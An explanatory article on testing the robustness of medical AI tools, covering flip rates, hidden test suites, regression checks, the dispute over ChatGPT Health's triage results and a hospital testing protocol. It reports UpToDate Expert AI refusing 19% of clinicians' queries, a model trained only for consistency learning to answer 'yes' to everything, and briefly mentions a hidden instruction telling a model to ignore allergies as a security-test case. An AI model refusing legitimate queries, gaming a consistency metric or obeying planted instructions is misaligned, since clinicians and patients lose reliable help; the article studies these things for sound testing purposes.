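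Training a model only for consistency can teach it to answer "yes" to everything, which gives a flip rate of zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, found that this happened to MedGemma-4B when they rewarded only consistent answers to reworded questions about chest X-rays. Rewarding accuracy as well cut the flip rate from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 82.3%.

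A model retrained to have a low flip rate at one hospital may also become less accurate at another. *PSF-Med* (2026), by the same researchers, compares versions of MedGemma-4B on X-rays from Boston and Valencia. The version with adapters trained in every layer had the lowest flip rate on the Boston data, 3.3%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. On the Valencia data, however, that version's accuracy was only 40.0%, while the original scored 59.0% and a version trained in just five layers scored 82.1%. A team that retrains a model to make it more robust therefore needs to repeat the accuracy tests on outside data as well as the robustness tests.

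### Keeping some tests hidden

A team can overfit to a test suite without training on it, by adjusting prompts until the tests pass. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 90%, and the team keeps whichever scores highest on 400 test messages. If the prompts' errors are independent, the chosen prompt will score about 92.8% by luck, then about 90% on new messages. The effect is smaller in practice because prompts for one model tend to fail on the same messages.

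To avoid this, someone outside the development team can keep a private set of tests and run it only on versions that are ready for release. Luz de Araujo and Roth's results suggest hiding whole kinds of change from the developers, because new cases of familiar tests produced misleadingly high scores. For example, the pharmacy chatbot's developers might see the typing errors but not the speech recognition errors.

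Public tests carry the added risk that a language model has been trained on them. *Securing Clinical Trust* (Talby, 2025) reports that MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks, keeps 14 of its 35 benchmarks private and restricts access to another 7. Pan and colleagues instead use a program that writes new versions of the questions for each model.

Hidden tests make failures hard to fix, because developers cannot see the cases that failed. One solution is to release the failed cases to them after each round, add those cases to the regular suite and write new hidden ones.

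### Conditions for release and regression tests

The team sets its release conditions before it sees the results. For the pharmacy chatbot, the team might require no dangerous recommendations in 300 independent interaction tests and a typo flip rate no more than two percentage points above run-to-run variation. If the chatbot misses either target, the team can repair it or narrow its intended use.

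After every later change, the team should run a regression test, which repeats the suite and compares the results with those of the version in use. This includes changes outside the tool's own code. Zhou points out that a model supplier's new version, an edited prompt, a different retrieval method or updated documents can all alter the answers. For example, a new leaflet might displace the one that states the maximum dose. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists broken formatting, which leaves output that other software can no longer read, among the problems that follow model updates.

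A new version can be better on average and still get some cases wrong that the old version answered correctly. Researchers call each of these cases a negative flip. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), the negative flip rate is the share of previously correct answers that the new version gets wrong. *MedMisBench* uses the same measure for false statements.

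Suppose an update to the clinic's triage tool corrects 20 of its 40 wrong answers on the original messages but breaks 12 of the 360 right ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and the negative flip rate is 12 / 360, or 3.3%. If the 12 are missed emergencies and the 20 are unnecessary urgent visits, the update makes the tool more dangerous. In the paper, no single signal reliably predicted which answers an update would break, so the team has to run the test cases to find them.

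Some researchers cap the negative flip rate at zero or a small constant when they train an updated model, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). A team could use the same cap as a release condition. A cap of zero is reasonable for the program that applies the colonoscopy guideline, because it always gives the same output for the same facts, but it is unworkable for the triage tool. When the clinic resubmitted identical messages, that tool changed 6 right answers to wrong ones.

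For such tools, *CASPER* (2026) favours comparing groups of similar cases, such as all misspelt messages about chest pain, because a single changed answer may be noise and an overall score can hide a serious decline in one group. *ReCatcher* (2025) found such a decline in programming, where GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports and declarations.

A supplier may also update a model without warning. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends fixing the model version where possible, rerunning the suite after even minor updates, and regularly submitting a few "canary" cases whose answers would reveal a change. The colonoscopy tool's developers recorded the exact revision of Phi-4 and run it on their own hardware, so a supplier's update cannot change its behaviour. Because the guideline rules are in a separate program, the developers can revise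 them without altering the model, though they still need to test the two together.

The suite needs new cases when diseases, drugs or guidelines change, even if the tool's version is fixed. For example, BioBERT dates from early 2019, so "COVID-19" was not in its vocabulary, as the KDnuggets article notes. A team that reran its 2019 tests in 2020 would have missed this gap, because none of the tests mentioned the disease.

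## Testing by hospitals, buyers and users

A hospital can test a finished product by submitting text and studying the answers. In January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, did this with OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, two days after its launch. Five people collected 960 responses in three days through the ordinary web page. The dispute over their results shows how much such tests depend on which cases testers choose and how they ask for an answer.

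### The test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test built from 30 scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers ran these 60 versions under 16 conditions, which combined four changes: the patient's race, the patient's gender, an obstacle to getting care, and a remark that played down the symptoms. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to pick one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask questions first.

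Three physicians used published guidelines to set the right level for each vignette. Half the vignettes had one right level, and the table shows the results for those. The other half were borderline, with two neighbouring levels acceptable.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
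| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 52% in the last row is 33 of 64 responses covering only two conditions, but it led to headlines such as Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. ChatGPT Health underrated worsening asthma in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In all 33 of these responses, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the tool didn't send patients with ketoacidosis to hospital, although it did in 27 of 32 responses.

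After a reviewer for the journal questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses for these four conditions right. Across all six emergency conditions, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%, but a different choice of conditions would have given a different figure. The published peer review also includes an objection that 16 versions of a vignette are not 16 separate tests when most of the changes barely affect the answer, and Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed.

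The asthma failure is still serious. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief, and in one version a blood test showed carbon dioxide building up. The tool's output mentioned the warning sign but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

### The effect of playing down symptoms

The paper's abstract attributes the remark to "family or friends" who "minimized symptoms", and reports an odds ratio of 11.7. That effect appeared only in the borderline cases. The tool's advice differed from its answer to the basic version in 3.3% of responses without the remark and 13.3% with it, a fourfold increase. The odds ratio is larger because it compares versions of the same case and uses odds rather than rates.

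Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, which Ramaswamy and colleagues describe as most of them but is close to an even split. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the tool underrated urgency in 17.9% of responses without the remark and 13.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The remark therefore made ChatGPT Health's borderline advice less stable, but not reliably less cautious.

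Race and gender had no significant effect either. The confidence interval for race was very wide, though, with the odds of underrating a Black patient's case ranging from about half to seven and a half times the odds when no race was named. The prompts named race only when the patient was Black, so the test changed the prompt's length along with the race.

The most worrying result involved a banner that ChatGPT Health can show, separately from the model's answer, with the number of a suicide crisis line. In one case involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, even though those results have no bearing on suicide risk. The researchers then tested seven such scenarios, each with and without normal results, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. A hospital that tested only the underlying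 model would have missed this fault.

### OpenAI's reply and a second set of tests

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". It told Medical Economics that the service is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. That is a fair objection to the prompt, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have caught the asthma case in a longer conversation.

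Ramaswamy and colleagues expected the opposite. They argued that results with real patients' messages would probably be no better, because their vignettes were complete and well organised. Neither side had tested its claim.

In an earlier version of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera attributed triage failures to the test format, "not model capability". They gave five models 17 scenarios they had written. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages and free-text answers. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care, the correct answer, in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct runs to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25,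 while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The word "only" was added to the title after a second experiment, which used the 60 original vignettes in their basic form. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered them in four formats, and a clinician checked that the rewritten messages kept the same facts and urgency.

| Format | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Underrated emergencies |
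|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | – |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time free text made the results worse. Every free-text answer scored as a miss on the emergencies advised getting care the same day. The four-level scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the two AI judges scored same-day advice as "within 24–48 hours". Whether that advice would have harmed an asthma patient depends on how soon that day the patient got care. Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present, and a single-message test cannot measure what happens next.

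The judging was uncertain. The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to patient-style messages. A physician reviewed 15 disputed answers and chose a level of care within the original study's accepted range for only 6, so the disagreement was partly about what care was appropriate.

### What survives of the 52%

The figure covers two conditions, one prompt and one version of the product. It is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic form, and the six models in the second experiment missed 17% with the same prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, so their results can't show that the product would have done better in another format.

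The repeated asthma failure and the erratic crisis banner remain valid findings about the January product, though the second set of tests did not examine the banner. The claim that the models would do better in natural conversation has held up less well, and no one in this exchange tested a conversation of several turns.

Forcing a chatbot to answer with a letter doesn't by itself produce a miss rate near 50%. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, also made chatbots choose one of four urgency levels, and the chatbots underrated 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In 97% of all errors, the chatbots rated the case as too urgent.

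In their reanalysis, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 original versions of two emergencies, asthma and ketoacidosis without test results, on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 16 responses without the playing-down remark and in 3 of 16 with it. The remark had not made ChatGPT Health less cautious in these clear emergencies. Two cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but a hospital considering a tool built on Claude Opus 4.6 would want to run the same test.

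The January results were out of date by July, when OpenAI announced a wider release on newer models in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users would get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that the free model had become better at recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space that Mount Sinai tested. The new version can draw on connected medical records, which OpenAI warns may still list a drug the patient has stopped taking. An outdated drug list is therefore a change worth adding to any new test.

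### Specialised tools compared with general models

Hospitals also have to choose between general models and products sold for medicine. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that answer clinicians' questions. The comparison used 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 prompts from HealthBench and 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone in New York had sent to the hospital's own GPT service. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the real queries without knowing which system wrote them. The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

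| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The real queries are the best evidence here, because OpenAI created HealthBench and the three general models in the comparison also served as its judges. The twelve clinicians often disagreed about individual answers, but all of them ranked the general models above the two clinical tools overall. The queries came from people who had chosen to ask a GPT model, though, and may differ from what a doctor would look up in UpToDate.

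The averages also combine different faults. OpenEvidence lost the most points on clarity, while UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for most of the others. A hospital would want to read the queries UpToDate refused before counting the refusals against it. The study found no significant difference in harmful content or invented facts.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reached the opposite ranking, with OpenEvidence first on every quality the experts rated. A buyer should check who ran and paid for each study, then test the tools on its own staff's questions, because counting studies can't show which ranking is right.

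A ranking of this kind also does not measure robustness, because Vishwanath and colleagues asked each question in only one form. The same limit applies to MedHELM, whose benchmarks are fixed medical tasks. A high place on its leaderboard is not evidence that a model's answers would stay correct if the input contained a typo or a misleading remark.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose and to handle errors in their inputs, but it sets no minimum score. This requirement was originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028. With either date, a hospital buying such a device in 2026 cannot assume that the vendor has met the requirement.

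In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. That exclusion doesn't cover tools that advise patients, but a tool's status also depends on its intended use, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". The general chatbots that a hospital's patients use, and many of the reference tools its doctors use, may therefore have had no FDA review.

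For devices it does review, the FDA can approve a plan for future updates, including the tests that each update must pass. A buyer should ask to see that plan.

Separate US rules cover certified health record software. Since January 2025, its developers have had to tell customers how they tested the predictive tools they supply, and to manage risks such as poor robustness. In December 2025, the government proposed removing the disclosure requirements.

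The English National Health Service's standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to keep a hazard log and make a safety case, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that puts the tool into use. A hospital could record each robustness failure in its hazard log. Neither standard specifies which changes to the text a vendor must test or how often the tool's answer may change as a result.

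In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Probably fewer had tested them on altered inputs, since that takes extra work.

### What to ask the vendor

Because the rules leave so much open, a buyer has to ask for the evidence itself.

| Request | What a useful answer contains |
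|---|---|
| Test inputs | Pairs of original and changed texts, or a random sample of them, so that a clinician can look for altered meanings |
| Results by type of change | For each change, the number of cases, new errors, corrections and run-to-run variation, with dangerous errors listed separately |
| Version | The exact model, instructions and reference documents tested, and whether the product on sale uses the same ones |
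| Source of the cases | The hospitals, specialties and languages, and whether the text came from real patients |
| Known failures | The failures that remain and the uses the vendor advises against |
| Updates | The notice period, the tests that follow each change, and how long the old version stays available |

A vendor cannot meet any of these requests with a single "robustness score". A vendor that keeps its tests hidden can still let the buyer read a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

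### A protocol for a hospital

A hospital considering a tool that sorts patients' messages by urgency can test it as follows. The test needs a clinician to lead it, a second clinician to help with the labels, and a few people to submit the messages.

1. Write a robustness specification and set the limits for dangerous errors before seeing any results.
2. Take 150 consecutive messages from a recent period, so that the mix matches ordinary work. Add 50 urgent messages from the past year, including any that staff misjudged, and report the two groups separately.
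3. Remove identifying details. Replace names with invented names instead of blanks, and move all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so that the text still reads normally and the intervals stay correct.
4. Have two clinicians label each message independently. Allow two acceptable answers for borderline cases, and include "today" as a level of urgency.
5. Make four changed versions of each message: one with local misspellings and abbreviations, one with a relative's remark that it is probably nothing, one with a decisive fact changed, and one with a needed fact removed. A clinician reads every version, sets the expected answer and replaces any that went wrong.
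6. Submit each original twice and each changed version once, in fresh sessions, through the product that staff will use. Record the date and version.
7. Count new errors and corrections for each change, compare them with the run-to-run variation, and read every missed emergency.
8. If the results are acceptable, run the tool alongside current practice for a few weeks with its answers hidden from staff. This exposes it to messages that nobody thought to test.

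The hospital needs to treat the labels with care because clinicians disagree on them. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 50 clinicians rated the same psychiatric cases, and two clinicians who read the same case chose the same level 63% of the time. If the hospital's two clinicians disagree on a third of the messages, it may not be unusual for a tool to disagree with one of them just as often.

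The protocol produces 1,200 submissions. Five people working at Mount Sinai's pace would need just under four days to make them. Reading the 800 changed messages at one minute each takes about 13 more hours, and this is the step teams are most likely to skip.

The hospital can then decide as follows.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The tool meets every limit, with the confidence intervals inside the limits | Buy, and repeat the test after each update |
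| Failures cluster in one kind of message that staff or software can identify beforehand | Restrict the tool and send those messages straight to a nurse |
| The tool does well, but the test is too small to rule out an unacceptable rate | Test more cases, or use the tool only where a person reads every message promptly |
| Dangerous errors have no clear pattern, or the vendor won't disclose the version | Refuse |

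The case in the third row will be common. If the tool misses none of the 50 added urgent messages, the true miss rate could still be about 6%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how soon a nurse reads the messages the tool marks as routine.

A restriction also has to work in practice. "Do not use for asthma" is useless if the tool reads messages before any person does. A simple filter that sends every message containing "inhaler" or "can't breathe" to a nurse would work better, but the filter also needs testing with misspellings.

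### A smaller test for a clinic or a single user

A clinic without technical staff can invent 20 cases based on its usual work, including five emergencies, and submit each one twice unchanged and once with a change that a clinician chose. At Mount Sinai's pace, the 60 submissions would take one person roughly a day. If the tool misses an emergency or ignores an allergy, the clinic has reason to reject it or to ask the vendor hard questions. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because a tool that fails in 14% of cases could still pass all 20.

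A user can try the minimal test described earlier, adding a remark such as "my friend thinks it's nothing" to one of the two questions. If the two answers differ in urgency, it is safer to follow the more urgent one and contact a clinician. The tool's stated confidence is little help. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the chatbots reported "high" confidence in 96% of their ratings, including all 23 that underrated an emergency.

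Nobody should run such a test during a possible emergency. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) advises people with worsening or alarming symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath, to seek care directly.

### Obstacles and contract terms

Many clinical products have no programming interface for testers. Vishwanath and colleagues had to query OpenEvidence and UpToDate by hand through a browser, which limited the number of cases. Automating the browser with a script may break the product's terms of use. A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, so it can ask then for a test account that accepts a file of cases and runs the same version as the live product.

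Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results. The hospital should strike out such a clause, or at least secure the right to share results with other hospitals and report dangerous failures to regulators. Sharing would also save staff time, because several hospitals could use one set of changes and hazards. Each would apply the set to its own notes, so no patient text would have to leave the hospital.

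Privacy law limits what the hospital may send to a vendor. De-identification software misses some names and dates, so a person should check the test texts. Real notes should never go into a consumer chatbot. The contract should bar the vendor from keeping the test texts or training on them. Otherwise the hospital risks a leak and loses its hidden test.

The hardest problem is that a developer can update a model without telling its users. The Mount Sinai researchers ran their main test on 9–11 January and the four textbook emergencies on 27 January, and they acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model in between. A buyer's contract can require 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its reference documents, allow time to repeat the test, and let the buyer leave without penalty if the new version breaks an agreed limit.

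Results from Weilnhammer and colleagues show why the hospital needs time to repeat the test. The researchers compared older and newer versions in four model families and found that overall accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +25.0 points. Gemini Pro had the 25-point gain, but its newer version recognised one fewer of the 28 emergencies. A drop of one case may be chance, but the hospital could detect it only by repeating the emergency cases.

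If another company supplies the model, the vendor may not be able to keep the old version either. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat some failed requests in August 2026, about five months after the original runs, Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they had used. A hospital should therefore ask how long the supplier has promised to keep the model running, and plan to run its next full test before that period ends.

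## What the tests can and cannot show about failures in real use

A triage tool that labels every message "routine" passes every invariance test, as does the tool that recommends amoxicillin to everyone. But the triage tool would miss all 97 urgent messages in the clinic's example test.

A pass shows only that the tested changes did no harm on the tested cases, so even thousands of passes cannot prove that typos never mislead the tool. Passes show even less if the developers tuned the tool to those tests. A single failure is more conclusive. It shows that the tool has a weakness, however well it scores elsewhere, if the change kept the clinical meaning and the wrong answer recurs when the tester repeats the test.

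To be valid, a failure also has to come from the tool rather than from how the tester asked the question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that changing the answer format alone can turn a triage failure into a pass. Even a valid failure does not show how often patients will encounter it.

Making a tool's answers more consistent does not make them correct. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave a general-purpose model Japanese descriptions of symptoms, including 24 urgent cases. Settings that removed nearly all randomness made the model's answers more reproducible, but it continued to underrate urgent symptoms. It would have scored better on an invariance test despite these errors.

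### Which failures the tests can reveal

The table below draws on three studies of people using AI tools. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had members of the public consult chatbots about invented illnesses. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, put a Google symptom checker into the Fitbit app. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial of an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics. The example of over-reliance comes from a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

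| Failure in use | Can the tests reveal it? | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable answers | Yes, with invariance tests | Two people in Bean and colleagues' study described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One reply advised lying down in a dark room, the other emergency care. |
| Consistent errors | Only with a known right answer or a directional test | Harada's model kept underrating urgent symptoms. |
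| Missing information | Partly, if the tester removes the facts that patients leave out | In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the first message was incomplete. |
| Speech-recognition errors | Partly, if the changed texts copy a recogniser's real mistakes | Invented example: "fifteen milligrams" becomes "fifty milligrams". |
| Change in patient population | Partly, because a test can alter one patient's details but not reproduce a new mix of illnesses | The right diagnosis was in Breda and colleagues' top five for 77.7% of Fitbit users and 72.6% of a general panel. |
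| Faulty integration with records | Only if the tests run through the whole product | In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, a settings error gave the AI adviser to some staff who were supposed to work without it. |
| Over-reliance by staff | No | Wrong suggestions cut inexperienced radiologists' correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. |

Swapping letters imitates speech recognition errors poorly, because recognisers tend to replace a word with another real word that sounds similar. Substituting homophones is closer. A hospital could do better by having staff read the test notes aloud on a ward and running the recordings through its own recogniser, so that the errors reflect local accents, background noise and drug names.

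The Kenyan settings error made the comparison between the two groups of staff less clear but did not feed wrong information to the tool. A similar mistake elsewhere could attach another patient's blood results to a note, and a tester who sends text straight to the model would not see it. Bean and colleagues had a similar fault when GPT-4o and Llama 3 stopped responding in time, and they had to replace 98 participants.

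Breda and colleagues treat the modest drop from 77.7% to 72.6% as a sign that the tool works outside its original setting. The result is some evidence of that, because the two groups had quite different illnesses. It gives little evidence of how the tool would perform in another country or language.

The tests can show least about over-reliance because it happens after the tool has answered. In the mammography experiment, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong. These figures don't transfer to text tools, because the product was fictional, its error rate was unusually high, and the task was reading images. But over-reliance also occurs with real automated readings.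 According to *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease, clinicians in one study accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

The harm that reaches patients is roughly

(share of cases the tool gets wrong) × (share of those wrong answers that staff act on).

A tool that scores better on a robustness test can still do more harm in real use if staff act on a larger share of its errors. Suppose one tool is wrong in 4% of cases and staff act on a quarter of its errors, so 1% of patients receive wrong care. A second tool is wrong in only 2% of cases, but staff trust it more and act on 60% of its errors, so 1.2% of patients receive wrong care.

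### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache during a night out. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that fitted each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026.

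When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

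The transcripts show where the knowledge went missing.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in the conversation | Right action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The first loss occurred because people left out details from the written scenario when they consulted the chatbot. The second occurred because many participants did not repeat the relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

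Command R+ was the weakest model at naming conditions on its own but had the highest figure in conversation. The margins of error overlap, but a buyer comparing solo scores would have had no reason to expect that order.

The 60-point gap between 94.9% and 34.5% exaggerates the damage. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, which gave them few chances to match the list. The gap in choosing the right action, which matters more to a patient, was about 12 points, and the models were often wrong about that even on their own. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse.

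### Why benchmarks and simulated patients missed it

To check whether exam questions would have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues collected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which a language model replaced the human participants as the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their behavior was also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never.

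The simulation did not predict human results well. When a scenario was 10 points easier for simulated patients, people's scores for choosing the action were only 2 to 3 points higher, compared with the roughly 10 points expected from a good simulation. For naming conditions, the difference was about zero for two models and slightly negative for the third. Each estimate rests on ten scenarios and has a wide margin of error, so a weak relationship is possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

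The researchers did not run a perturbation suite, so their results cannot show whether one would have predicted better than the tests they tried. Like those tests, a suite is limited because it starts with a finished message and stops at the reply. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the step before the message the "preformulation gap", which doctors normally close by taking a history. It cites an older outpatient study in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the diagnosis that was eventually accepted in 66 of 80 new patients.

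Tests that delete facts can cover part of this gap if the tester knows which facts people omit. They also need more than one turn. In 7 of the 16 conversations that began with an incomplete message, the participant gave more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Scoring only the first reply would have led to wrong judgments of those conversations.

### Later studies with better results

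All three models in the trial are old. Bean and colleagues write that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people would get better results with them. Later studies suggest that conversation design and user training both affect those results.

Breda and colleagues studied 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms to a tool built on Gemini 2.0 Flash between June 2025 and April 2026. One group steered the conversation, as people do with an ordinary chatbot. In the other four groups, the tool was instructed to gather more information before settling on a diagnosis, which raised diagnostic accuracy by about 28% on average. For 517 participants whose own clinician had given a diagnosis, the tool's list of possible diagnoses was also more accurate than lists by doctors who read the same transcripts.

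This supports Bean and colleagues' account of the first loss and offers a remedy. The study did not test the second loss, because it scored the tool's list and not what users decided to do. The doctors had to work from an interview that the tool had conducted, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis to compare with. Google employees ran the study on a Google model.

A clinician who sees the patient after the chatbot can also make up for the patient's difficulty in using its answers. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Some talked to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, who received its report. Consultations shortened from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes, and patients found communication easier. The researchers detected no sign in the doctors'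 notes that doctors had copied the chatbot's content. This is encouraging evidence against over-reliance, but the researchers did not plant errors in the reports, so the trial does not show how many errors doctors would have caught.

Trained users also do well with language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Only 68 students took part, and they knew what information a diagnosis requires.

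A much larger trial could show more about the general public. Its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), describes 6,360 people in China who judged a case unaided, then judged it again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. Comparing the two judgments can show whom the tool helped or misled. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry gives no results.

### How many robustness tests resemble clinical work?

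The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, published in May 2026, examines a different weakness, the realism of the tests. Its reviewers searched for studies from January 2023 to September 2025 and found 33 that tested the robustness of language models for medical decisions. Two physicians judged whether a clinician could plausibly send each kind of input in ordinary work.

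| Verdict | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 11 | Changing a secondary symptom or a laboratory value |
| Some tests plausible, others not | 3 | – |
| Implausible: intent to deceive | 15 | Asking the model to explain why a wrong answer is right |
| Implausible: does not fit clinical work | 3 | Replacing medical terms with a blank marker |
| Implausible: changes a basic attribute | 1 | Swapping the patient's gender |

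None of the ten studies that used only adversarial prompts counted as plausible. Studies with an expert in the relevant field were plausible only somewhat more often (8 of 19) than those without one (3 of 14). Nearly all the studies tested isolated prompts, whereas a doctor revises a diagnosis as new results arrive.

The reviewers judged the gender-swap tests too harshly. The tool under test never receives the instruction to swap a patient's gender, which nobody in a clinic would give. It receives a note about a man and a note about a woman, and both could be ordinary. Realism depends on the changed text, not the method that produced it. Giving each study a single verdict also hides variation within the study. The reviewers classed *Beyond Benchmarks* as implausible, although its tests include believable distractions as well as logic puzzles.

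The count of 11 in 33 is therefore a rough guide, and the reviewers call their classification preliminary. Their distinction between deception and ordinary error is more useful. A false allergy entry caused by a mistake at handover belongs in a test of routine care, while a hidden instruction telling the model to ignore allergies belongs in a security test. Tests that delete information should also resemble real notes, by writing "not documented" or omitting the subject instead of inserting a blank marker.

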